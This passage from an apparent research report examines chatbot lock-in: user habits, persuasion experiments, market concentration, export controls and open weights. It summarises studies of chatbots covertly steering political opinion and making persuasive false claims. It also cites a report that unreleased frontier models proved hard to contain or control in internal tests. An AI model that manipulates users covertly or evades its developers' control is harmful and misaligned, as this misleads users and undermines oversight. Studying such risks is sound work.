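Other habits keep people with their first model. Four participants in Pyo and colleagues' study sometimes avoided switching because the familiar model already had information about them. A wildlife photographer said Gemini knew he was crazy about birds, whereas Claude would think he was "a weirdo". Three participants tended to blame their own instructions for a bad answer and reworded them instead of trying another model. First impressions may matter too. In Awan and colleagues' survey, people whose first chatbot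 was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, while those who had started with another rated it 2.82.

People can stay attached to one chatbot after trying another. Apptopia compared people's app use in the 30 days before and after they downloaded a second chatbot. In three of the four combinations it studied, they kept using the new app but spent more time in the old one than before. In the fourth, ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5 percent less time in ChatGPT.

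### Companies that choose the model for the user

Many people get answers from models they did not choose. A company can send a customer's question to any model, and the customer may see only the company's name. Awan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures of 150 technical leaders, most of whose organisations used several models at once.

*Demand for LLMs* (2025) examined requests that apps send through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Two popular programming apps and two chat apps each used a mix of models. The data combine all of an app's users, so they do not show whether any one person received answers from several models.

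Software can also change models in the middle of a task. *MTRouter* (2026) describes a program that picks a model for each step, trying to complete the task at low cost. In successful runs on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, it switched models about five times.

Routing can lead people to use a foreign model without knowing it. Customers of the American firms that use Qwen, for instance, may have relied on a Chinese model while telling a pollster that they use only ChatGPT. But a router normally passes on one answer at a time, so the customer has no other answer to compare it with.

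Routing might still help by keeping the feedback loop between each model and its users small, but only if each model learned mainly from its own users. If most companies chose the same cheap model, routing could instead make that model's feedback loop larger.

### Whether people compare political and moral answers

Four of the ten people in Pyo and colleagues' study checked important answers with a second model. All ten already used several models, so the share among ordinary users is presumably lower. None of the four listed a chatbot from outside the United States, and they worried mainly about factual errors, not political slant.

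The participants' methods also reduced the benefit of a second opinion. One participant pasted Claude's answer into ChatGPT and asked what it thought, so the second opinion was not independent. Another gave ChatGPT's answer to Gemini and asked for supporting evidence, then asked ChatGPT whether the evidence was correct. Asking only for support makes the second model's answer less likely to include objections.

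The closest international evidence is about news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) surveyed people in 45 markets and found that 10 percent used chatbots for news each week. A third of these users asked a chatbot how reliable a news source was. In 27 of the markets, 9 percent of respondents used chatbots for news and 4 percent often or always clicked through to the original source, which implies that nearly half of the users did so. Chatbot users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to click because they wanted to verify something. These figures do not show how many people put the same question to two chatbots.

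No survey seems to have asked people whether they check political or moral answers against a second model, let alone one from another country, even though the share who do is the number that matters most for the safeguard. A pollster could ask people to recall the last political or moral question they put to a chatbot, then ask whether they put it to another chatbot and, if so, which one.

Based on the Ipsos figures, no more than roughly 3 percent of US adults could have deliberately compared an American model with a foreign one in a typical week, since that requires using both. The limit is higher over a year, because people may turn to a foreign model only for an occasional important question. National samples also contain too few senior officials and executives to show how they use models, though their habits matter more for lock-in than those of most users.

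## Experiments on people who get answers from biased or conflicting models

A choice of models helps only if people respond sensibly when one model is slanted or when several disagree. In experiments, a single conversation with a chatbot set up to persuade can change many people's opinions, but a slant that appears only occasionally in everyday use has much less effect. People defer less to AI when they see conflicting answers, but they are more reassured than they should be when the answers agree. This evidence is indirect, because no published experiment seems to have shown people how models from different countries answer questions about values.

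### How far one slanted model moves opinion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a slanted chatbot under conditions close to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

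Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a persuasive conversation.

Part of the gap is presumably due to exposure, since someone who mostly wants recipes and help with emails gives a chatbot few chances to argue about economic policy. The result is less reassuring about lock-in than about the next election, because the covert effect would reach about 6.5 points in a year if it kept growing at the same rate. Nobody knows whether it would, since persuasion tends to fade but a slanted chatbot can keep repeating itself.

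When people do take part in a persuasive conversation, AI persuades them more than human experts do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, mostly about British policy. On a 100-point scale of agreement, AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In another test, where people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

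The AI's advantage over the best debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied. Users therefore cannot count on noticing a falsehood during the conversation, which is a good reason to want a second source.

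Warnings may not help much either. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers told some participants that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory. Their belief in it still fell by 9.1 points, not detectably less than among people who got no warning.

These effects shrink with time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 percent of the change remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, after a median of ten months, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

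Experiments during election campaigns have found smaller immediate changes. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes one in which about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in earlier elections. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside studies. It may be rare, or it may be hard to detect.

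### Slant without a campaign to persuade

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models instructed to argue for a side with models left to their natural leaning. The instructed models were clearly persuasive, but the natural leaning had no detectable effect. The estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

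*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), by contrast, found that people's opinions shifted in spoken conversations with an AI even when it had no explicit instruction to persuade. The size and direction of the shift depended on the stance involved.

A biased model's influence probably also depends on the topic. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Republicans and Democrats used a liberal, conservative or neutral model to learn about political topics, without being told that it might be biased. The researchers deliberately chose lesser-known topics, and the biased models influenced people's decisions. Participants in the eight-week experiment, by contrast, already had a view about the policy, and the chatbot could address it only when the subject came up.

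Covert slant is therefore likely to do the most harm when people ask about unfamiliar subjects, as an American asking DeepSeek about Baltic security or a Mandarin speaker asking Mistral about Xinjiang may be doing. The null result for natural leanings might not extend to such cases, because denying that the camps in Xinjiang exist is a much larger distortion than leaning slightly left or right.

### Whether a second answer corrects the first

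When an AI has misled people, a correction can undo the damage if they receive it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase.

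The researchers supplied those corrections, but ordinary users have to look for their own and may have little inclination to do so. People whose AI had promoted the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than people whose AI had argued against the conspiracy.

In other experiments, people see several answers at once. In an early one, 252 British and American adults read one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. People who saw conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable but understood the material better. The gain in understanding was clear with two passages but not with three.

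Conflict between passages also made people defer to them less. When every passage gave the same answer, 54 of the 57 people who had started with a different one adopted it. When three passages split two to one, 38 of 54 switched to the majority's answer. But when two of the three passages were wrong, 11 of the 16 people who had started with the right answer still gave it up. All the passages were presented as coming from one assistant, so a reader could blame the conflict on a faulty program. If the passages came from rival models, the conflict might instead look like disagreement among experts.

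In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested separate AI advisers on 348 people, in Japanese. Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend or whether a speed-dater wanted to meet their partner again. They answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs that were each right 70 percent of the time, and then answered again.

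Having three advisers instead of one raised average accuracy from 70.6 to 73.7 percent for predicting income and median accuracy from 64 to 68 percent for dating, but made no significant difference for reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. The advisers were variants of one statistical method trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many errors, which may be why adding more helped so little.

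The most useful results concern cases in which a participant's first answer differed from that of most of the three advisers. The figures are average shares of such cases:

| Task | Advisers | Majority right: person switched | Majority wrong: person kept own right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 21% |
| Income | Split | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 42% |
| Reoffending | Split | 31% | 75% |
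| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 32% |
| Dating | Split | 37% | 65% |

One dissenting adviser therefore made people much less likely to follow a wrong majority, but also less likely to follow a right one. This may be worthwhile for someone worried about lock-in, since it keeps people using their own judgement. But when five advisers split three to two, consulting them did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. Some participants found the disagreement confusing, and others felt they had to go along with the majority.

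*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether agreement reassures people even when it is uninformative. Participants in a task about used-car prices got advice from an AI that used more than one kind of input. The researchers made the advice right 75 percent of the time whether or not its parts agreed, but participants still treated agreement as reassuring. They never learned which answers were right, so they could not discover that agreement was uninformative. Users of commercial chatbots often don't learn which answers to political questions are right either.

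### Choosing a congenial model

Experimenters decide which answers people see, but ordinary users can choose a model that confirms their beliefs, just as they can choose a newspaper that does. Psychologists call this selective exposure. In *Generative Echo Chamber*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) found that people asked an AI search tool more one-sided questions than they asked a conventional one, and that the bias was worse when the AI tool's answers favored their opinion.

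He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1 to test which one people choose and what happens when they can't choose. One drew on left-leaning news sites and was told to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. In the first experiment, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines, then checked four with one chatbot and four with the other.

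Both chatbots generally raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, even among people whose politics opposed the chatbot's. The main exception was that true headlines politically distant from the reader gained less trust when a politically distant chatbot confirmed them. Wrong and inconclusive verdicts also shifted trust. Since nobody checked the same headline with both chatbots, the experiment does not show what people do when the two contradict each other.

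When participants in the second experiment could choose a chatbot, 88.8 percent of liberals took the left-leaning one and 64.2 percent of conservatives took the right-leaning one. So people were willing to learn from a chatbot that leaned the other way when they had to use it, but most would not have picked it. A product that automatically shows a rival model's answer might do more good than one that only lets users choose a model.

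Rewarding people for accuracy may not remove the preference. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and then chose one, with an incentive to be accurate. Democrats and Republicans still differed in their choices, and participants tended to stay with a model they had chosen before.

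The implications for foreign models depend on why people choose as they do. With two models, the paper gives the probability of choosing the more congenial one as 1/(1 + e^(−2αd)), where 2d is how much closer that model is to the user on a political scale from −1 to 1, and α is how strongly the user cares about that difference. The probability is 73 percent if 2d is 0.1 and α is 10, but also if 2d is 0.5 and α is 2. The choices alone therefore cannot show whether users care a lot about a small difference or less about a large one.

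If a foreign model's politics are further away, so that the difference is 0.5, a user with an α of 2 would still choose it 27 percent of the time, but one with an α of 10 would choose it less than 1 percent of the time. These values of α are only illustrations. The paper's title refers to another effect, in which models may drift apart as they learn from politically different users. That would preserve variety in the market but reduce how much of it each person sees.

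Some evidence suggests that people want more from AI advisers than agreement. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 British and American adults a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three AI advisers answered each dilemma. The first recommended the option that the person's values favoured, for reasons that appealed to those values. The second recommended the same option for different reasons. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option.

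Participants chose to consult this last adviser most often, in 40 percent of cases, 8 to 10 points more than either of the others. When they considered using the advisers for new tasks, their preference shifted towards the one that matched them on both counts. They rejected all three advisers in 12 percent of choices about consultation, but in 38 percent of choices about letting an AI act on their behalf.

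This suggests that people will listen to an unwelcome recommendation if it is based on values they hold. But Park and colleagues inferred from the questionnaire which option each person would favour, so some participants may have agreed with the supposedly unwelcome advice. They also did not test an adviser that differed from the participant in both its recommendation and its reasons, as a model with a foreign moral outlook often might.

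### What a country label changes

A sensible user would discount a foreign model's answers more heavily on subjects its government controls. A Chinese model deserves little trust when it describes the events of June 1989, but there is no obvious reason to doubt it more than an American one about whether social media is bad for people, and dismissing it on that question too would waste a second opinion.

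Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested the effect of telling 403 American adults that a chatbot was either DiscoveryAI, from an American company, or ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. In both cases the chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's position. The debate lasted three rounds and was about either government surveillance or the claim that social media makes people stupid.

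Participants' average agreement with the chatbot's side rose from 25.4 to 35.8, on a scale where 100 means full agreement. The label made no significant difference, and the experiment was large enough to rule out all but a fairly small effect. Before the debate, participants considered the Chinese model less well-intentioned and less honest, but just as competent. They disparaged the AI or its origin in only 10 of 1,209 messages. Inattention does not explain the result, because the researchers excluded anyone who could not recall the chatbot's name and country.

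Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that labels offer weak protection against foreign influence. The result is also encouraging if we want people to consider a foreign model's arguments. But neither topic gave people much reason to discount an argument because it came from a foreign model. People can weigh an argument about social media for themselves, while a claim about events in Xinjiang depends much more on trust in the source. A test of whether people discount fairly would need to include both kinds of topic and check whether the label matters only where it should.

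In China, attitudes to a model's origin seem to depend on attitudes to institutions. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 Chinese users about DeepSeek and ChatGPT. Users with more trust in institutions felt more emotional trust in DeepSeek than in ChatGPT, and the gap was smaller among users with less. The survey cannot show that one kind of trust causes the other. If people's choice of model follows the same pattern, those who already doubt official accounts would be the most likely to consult a foreign one.

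### The missing trial

Even the large comparisons of models use models from only one country. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models, all from American companies, on 19,145 people and found Claude the most persuasive and Grok the least. The experiment on labels varied the stated country but not the model. The experiments on conflicting advice used variants of one system and questions with known answers.

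A trial that filled this gap would use real answers from models whose differences auditors have already measured. It would cover suppressed facts, slanted accounts and contested values separately, because a good response to each is different. Researchers could randomly assign people to five groups:

| Group | What each person sees | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One model from their own country | Baseline |
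| 2 | Three models from their own country | Shows the effect of extra answers |
| 3 | Three models from different countries, with labels | Shows what foreign models add to group 2 |
| 4 | The same answers as group 3, without labels | Shows the effect of knowing the origin |
| 5 | One domestic answer, with buttons that reveal the foreign ones | Shows whether people look |

The researchers could measure accuracy and confidence on factual questions, but for values they would need other measures, such as whether people know that a question is disputed and whether they can state the best argument against their own view. They should also measure how widely opinions vary within each group. A fall in that variation would be the closest an experiment could come to detecting early lock-in, and it could happen even if the average opinion stayed the same.

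Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of δ standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers need about 15.7/δ² people in each group. That is about 1,600 for a difference of 0.1, but nearly 14,000 for a difference as small as the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. Asking people their opinions beforehand would reduce these numbers considerably. If opinions roughly followed a bell curve, detecting a 5 percent difference in their standard deviation would take about 3,300 people per group.

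The trial should also last for months, and participants should ask their own questions as well as the researchers'. People might open the foreign answers out of curiosity in the first week and then stop, and a single session wouldn't show that.

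## Market shares, export rules and bans: whether rival models stay available

People can compare models from different countries only if those models are available, reasonably good and legal to use. During 2026 users spread across more companies, but those that gained most outside China were American. Chinese models are the main alternative to American ones, and both governments limit the choice between them, China by blocking American chatbots and the United States by restricting the chips that Chinese developers can use.

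### How users divide between companies

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a total of 1.2 billion weekly users in September, up from the 900 million that OpenAI reported for ChatGPT earlier in the year. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. The gap between the two services is larger than the difference between these totals, because someone who opens an app once a month counts toward the monthly total but not toward most weekly totals.

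Sensor Tower (2026) measures every service the same way, by counting people who use either its app or its website. ChatGPT's share of users fell from more than half in January to 46.4 percent at the end of May, according to Tech Newsday's report on these figures, *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). Gemini had 27.7 percent and Claude 10.3 percent. Tech Digest adds that the other assistants, including DeepSeek, each had less than 5 percent, which means that no European assistant reached 5 percent.

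Sensor Tower's app data miss most of China, so data on Chinese services must come from a separate source. TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026) gives estimates for May from QuestMobile, a Chinese app-data company. In those estimates, ByteDance's Doubao was far ahead of its domestic rivals.

| Service | Developer's country | Monthly users, May 2026 | Share of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | United States | 1,100 million | 41% |
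| Gemini | United States | 662 million | 25% |
| Doubao | China | 382 million | 14% |
| Claude | United States | 245 million | 9% |
| Qwen | China | 167 million | 6% |
| DeepSeek, in China only | China | 130 million | 5% |

The table leaves out smaller services and DeepSeek's users abroad. It also counts a person once for each service they use. The three Chinese apps have 679 million users between them, but QuestMobile found only 499 million users of all such apps in China, so at least 90 million people there must use two or all three. These people get answers from more than one company, but the companies are all under the same government.

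The market looks more even when measured by users than by sessions. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had over 81 percent of sessions across six chatbots in September, and that no rival reached 10 percent. ChatGPT's sessions had been roughly flat for a year, but they began to rise again in July, after its share of users had fallen below half. Many people who have tried a rival evidently still use ChatGPT for most of their chats.

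The same is true in China, where Qwen has more users than DeepSeek, but they open it much less often. In September the average Qwen user opened the app fewer than 20 times, compared with 65.9 times for DeepSeek and 72.0 for Doubao, according to the financial news site 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026). The QuestMobile report it covers concludes that the race to sign up new users is nearly over and that companies now compete for frequent use.

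### Concentration by company and by country

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the companies' squared market shares. A monopoly scores 1 and four companies of equal size score 0.25, so dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 0.18.

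For the six services in the table, the index by provider is

0.41² + 0.25² + 0.14² + 0.09² + 0.06² + 0.05² ≈ 0.26,

which is equivalent to about 3.8 companies of equal size. To calculate it by jurisdiction, we add up the shares of companies that answer to the same government. The American services have 75 percent of the total and the Chinese ones 25 percent, so the index is 0.75² + 0.25² ≈ 0.62, equivalent to 1.6 countries of equal size.

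The second figure is higher because the square of a sum is larger than the sum of the squares. Treating ChatGPT and Gemini as one supplier adds 2 × 0.41 × 0.25 ≈ 0.20 to the index, more than half the difference between the two figures. When someone switches from ChatGPT to Gemini, concentration by provider falls, but concentration by jurisdiction stays the same.

PYMNTS cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's contract with the US Department of Defense in February 2026 led to a measurable rise in ChatGPT uninstalls. Claude reached first place in the American App Store that month, after Anthropic had publicly declined a similar contract. Some people will apparently change providers over values, as a competitive market is supposed to allow. But both companies are subject to the same US export rules, procurement orders and courts.

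The worldwide index also exaggerates the choice that any one person has, because China's market is largely separate from the rest. Calculating it for each market gives a different picture:

| Market, May 2026 | Equal-sized providers | Equal-sized jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| The six services together | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Services that Sensor Tower tracks | 3.3 | At most 1.1 |
| The three largest apps in China | 2.4 | 1.0 |

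The second row assumes that DeepSeek is the only sizeable foreign service in Sensor Tower's data. One country's services hold nearly all of each market, and the combined figure is higher only because a different country dominates each one. The world as a whole still has some variety, but very few people encounter both countries' models.

Concentration outside China is much higher if we measure sessions instead of users. ChatGPT's 81 percent share of sessions gives an index of at least 0.66, equivalent to about 1.5 providers. Sessions are probably the better measure for the feedback loop between a model and its users, because they track the volume of conversation, but user counts may matter more for triangulation if people only need a second app that they know how to use.

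### Why few companies train the strongest models

A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model. If training costs $1 billion, that is $1 per user for a company with a billion users and $100 per user for one with ten million. The larger company can charge less or spend more on its next model, and so attract more users. Serving each extra user also costs money, which limits this advantage but does not remove it.

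Skilled AI workers are spread more widely across countries than the computers they need. *Vassals vs. Rivals* (Chavez, 2023), an essay for the legal site Lawfare, reports that India ranks second in the world for AI talent and 59th for AI infrastructure. The United States and China together typically produced about half of the significant research in each area of AI. Money was less evenly divided than research. In 2022, American AI companies received $47.4 billion, Chinese ones $13.4 billion and British ones, in third place, $4.4 billion.

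Those figures predate the current boom, but the present ranking of models fits them. The strongest publicly available models are American, and the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind.

A lag of some months makes little difference to many questions about values. An old model can describe what happened in Beijing in June 1989 as well as a new one, if its developer allows it. The lag matters more for long or difficult work, where users have good reason to want the strongest model. Since people tend to stay with a familiar chatbot, the one they use for work is probably also the one they ask about politics. Users who pass over a foreign model because it is slightly worse at programming could therefore miss a different view of Taiwan.

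### The American rule on remote access to chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China for several years. Chinese developers could still rent such chips in other countries' data centres and use them over the internet. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, issued a rule against this. The rule's stated purpose is to prevent companies from circumventing the existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS 2026).

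*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that since 19 November exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. The requirement applies when those companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting computing power through a foreign subsidiary.

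Citing unnamed sources, The Business Times (2026) reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

Releasing models less often puts a developer further behind on average, even if each new model is no further behind at release. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, and each one matches the best American model of six months earlier. If American models improve steadily, the developer's newest model is six months behind at release and twelve months behind just before its successor arrives, so it is nine months behind on average. With one release a year, the average lag is twelve months. Fewer chips would probably also leave each new model further behind at release.

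The estimate assumes that Moonshot loses all its access, but the rule requires licences, which the government could grant. Chinese developers may also respond by relying on Chinese chips, which would be slower at first but would leave their models less exposed to US government decisions. The rule does not seem to stop an American host from offering DeepSeek's published models to its own customers, because the computing power would not be for a Chinese company.

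The rule may also affect countries other than China. Morrison Foerster note that it adds licence requirements for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will divert the chips. Exports to qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. A Malaysian company that wants to train its own model may therefore have to wait for American permission to buy chips, while a qualifying American cloud company in Malaysia does not. This gives local developers a reason to rent computing power from American companies, and it gives the American government some influence over which countries can train large models.

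### Models that the public cannot use

Comparisons of public models leave out the strongest models. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

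OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

A company may have good reasons to withhold a dangerous model, but withholding it makes it harder to compare with other models. Auditors cannot ask it about Taiwan or corporal punishment, and users cannot find out whether its answers differ from those of its public predecessor. If the company's leaders take its advice on strategy or policy, they may have no equally capable outside model to check it against.

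Few people are in this position, but they are among the powerful actors on whom lock-in depends. A public market with dozens of chatbots does little to correct the judgement of a few executives who use something better. The two companies could in principle test each other's models, which would provide a second opinion from another provider but not from another jurisdiction. Axios' report does not establish whether any Chinese laboratory has a comparable model.

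If American companies delay releasing their best models, Chinese developers may catch up with the American models the public can use while falling further behind the unreleased ones. The public would then have a better choice of models, even as the gap in capability between the two countries widened.

### Who blocks whom

China's internet filters block ChatGPT. Nikkei Asia reported in February 2023 that Chinese regulators had also told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer access to it because its uncensored answers alarmed them. Since the Interim Measures took effect later that year, foreign companies have been able to enter the market legally only by accepting Chinese content rules, as Apple did by building Qwen into its products.

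American companies also restrict Chinese access to their models. OpenAI does not offer its services in mainland China, and in July 2024 it began blocking developers there from reaching its models through other software. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from China or other countries it does not serve. It argued that the governments of those countries can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

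Restrictions on Chinese models are mostly narrower. Australia, Taiwan and Italy have barred DeepSeek from government systems, according to *Chinese AI Models Face Global Trust Deficit Due to Censorship* (2026), a summary of an East Asia Forum article by the Indian news agency IANS. Italy's data protection authority went further in January 2025, ordering DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data because it found the company's explanation of how it handled the data inadequate.

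| Who restricts | What they restrict | Who loses access | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | ChatGPT and other foreign services without approval | The public | Control of content |
| OpenAI | Its own models | Users in China and other unsupported countries | None in detail |
| Anthropic | Its own models | The same, plus companies they own abroad | Security |
| Australia and Taiwan | DeepSeek | Government staff | Security |
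| Italy | DeepSeek's service | The public | Privacy |

None of the democratic governments in the table gives censorship as its main reason for restricting DeepSeek, though DeepSeek's censored answers are the best-documented difference between it and American models. An official in Canberra who is barred from using DeepSeek on a work computer can still use it at home, but a person in Shanghai who wants to ask ChatGPT about Xi Jinping has to get around blocks by both the Chinese government and OpenAI. The restrictions are therefore tightest for the people who would learn most from a foreign model.

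Privacy orders are easier to reverse than political ones, because a company can comply with them without changing what its model says. Italy's privacy authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 and allowed it back within about a month, after OpenAI made changes. South Korea suspended new downloads of DeepSeek in February 2025 and allowed them again in April. To get China to lift its block, a foreign developer would have to change its model's answers, and the model would then no longer be much of an alternative to Chinese models.

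### Foreign demand for censored models

ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that censorship has not put foreign users off Chinese models, which could have removed them from the market without any ban. When the search company Baidu introduced Ernie Bot in 2023, observers predicted that censorship would keep any Chinese model from competing abroad. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have since built models that do.

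The East Asia Forum article takes nearly the opposite view. It calls censorship a "stability tax" on Chinese AI, and IANS cites the article's estimate that downloads of DeepSeek's app fell from 171 million in 2025 to 35 million in the first half of 2026. That compares a full year with half a year. At the same pace, 2026 would end with 70 million downloads, a fall of about 59 percent instead of 80. The 2025 total also includes the surge of interest after DeepSeek released its R1 model that January, and people who already have the app do not need to download it again.

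The two accounts can both be right, because they concern different customers. The East Asia Forum article acknowledges that software developers often adopt Chinese open-weight models, which perform comparably at a lower cost. A developer who needs a program to sort invoices has no reason to care what the model says about Tibet. Consumers outside China overwhelmingly prefer American chatbots, and most large companies buy from American providers or cloud platforms.

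This kind of adoption helps rival models stay available by keeping Chinese developers in business. It helps much less with triangulation, since a customer of the invoice program never sees a Chinese model's political answers. It also means that DeepSeek's weak position as an app is a poor predictor of how long Chinese models will last.

### Open weights as a reserve

Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither it nor its government can take them back. If China ordered DeepSeek to close, or the United States banned its app, existing copies of its models would still run on computers around the world. A court could make hosting them illegal in one country, but it could not find and delete every private copy.

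Open weights may provide a way around the double block on American chatbots in China. American companies publish some open-weight models too, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. China's rules on generative AI apply to services for the public, so they do not appear to cover someone who runs a downloaded model for private use. But getting a copy and setting it up takes technical skill, so few people can do this.

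Hardware also limits who can run open-weight models themselves. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters. Even when heavily compressed, to four bits per parameter, its weights take up about 336 gigabytes, many times the memory of an ordinary laptop. At the same compression, a model with 8 billion parameters needs only about 4 gigabytes, but small models make more mistakes. Most people therefore still need a company to host a large open-weight model for them, and governments can regulate that company.

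Downloaded models also become outdated. R1 matched or beat its Western competitors in mathematics and coding when it came out in January 2025, but hardly anyone would now choose it for demanding work. If developers stopped publishing new weights, the best open model would fall further behind the newest models every month. It would also lack information about later events unless its user connected it to a search engine, whose results would then influence its answers.

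Age is less of a drawback when the purpose is to preserve a moral outlook. A copy of a 2026 model will express the same range of opinions in 2050, however much later models differ. That might be useful to historians, or to a society that suspected its current models expressed too narrow a range. But a reserve of old models protects people only if they consult it, and few will consult a model that is decades out of date when a current one is far more capable. The reserve's main value may be as a starting point for training new models, which someone would have to pay for.

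The availability of future models is less certain. Companies publish weights for their own reasons, such as attracting developers, and can stop when those reasons no longer apply. A government could also ban the publication of open weights if it came to see them as a security risk. Copies already in circulation would remain after a ban, but the supply of open models would stop growing.

### National models and their foreign foundations

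In 2018 the investor Kai-Fu Lee predicted that some countries would be forced to become a "vassal state" of the United States or China in AI. Chavez argued in 2023 that the world was turning out to be less divided than Lee had predicted. A government research centre in the United Arab Emirates had trained its own model, Falcon, and released it openly. France had announced €40 million for its AI companies, and its public investment bank had joined a €105 million investment in Mistral four weeks after the company was founded. More than 60 countries had adopted AI strategies since the late 2010s.

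A government can keep one of these models going for the sake of its language or security even if hardly anyone uses it, whereas a private company with so few users would close. But the government can also withdraw its support. Britain considered building a national model, which the press called BritGPT, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak softened his commitment within months.

National models are also less independent than the word "national" suggests. Falcon was trained on Amazon's cloud service, probably in the Emirates, and Chavez found that most governments were willing to rely on American cloud companies. He saw this as an opportunity for cooperation and warned against closing off national systems. He had held senior policy positions at Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn, which have an interest in those systems staying open.

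Many national developers also begin with another country's open-weight model and train it further on text in their own language. That costs a small fraction of what pretraining from nothing would. The developers' own documentation names the base model, and often the product's name does too. These examples all date from 2025:

| Model | Country | Base model | Developer of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
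| Llama-PLLuM | Poland | Llama 3.1 | Meta, United States |
| Llama-Krikri | Greece | Llama 3.1 | Meta, United States |
| Qwen-SEA-LION v4 | Singapore | Qwen3 | Alibaba, China |
| K2 Think, first version | United Arab Emirates | Qwen2.5 | Alibaba, China |

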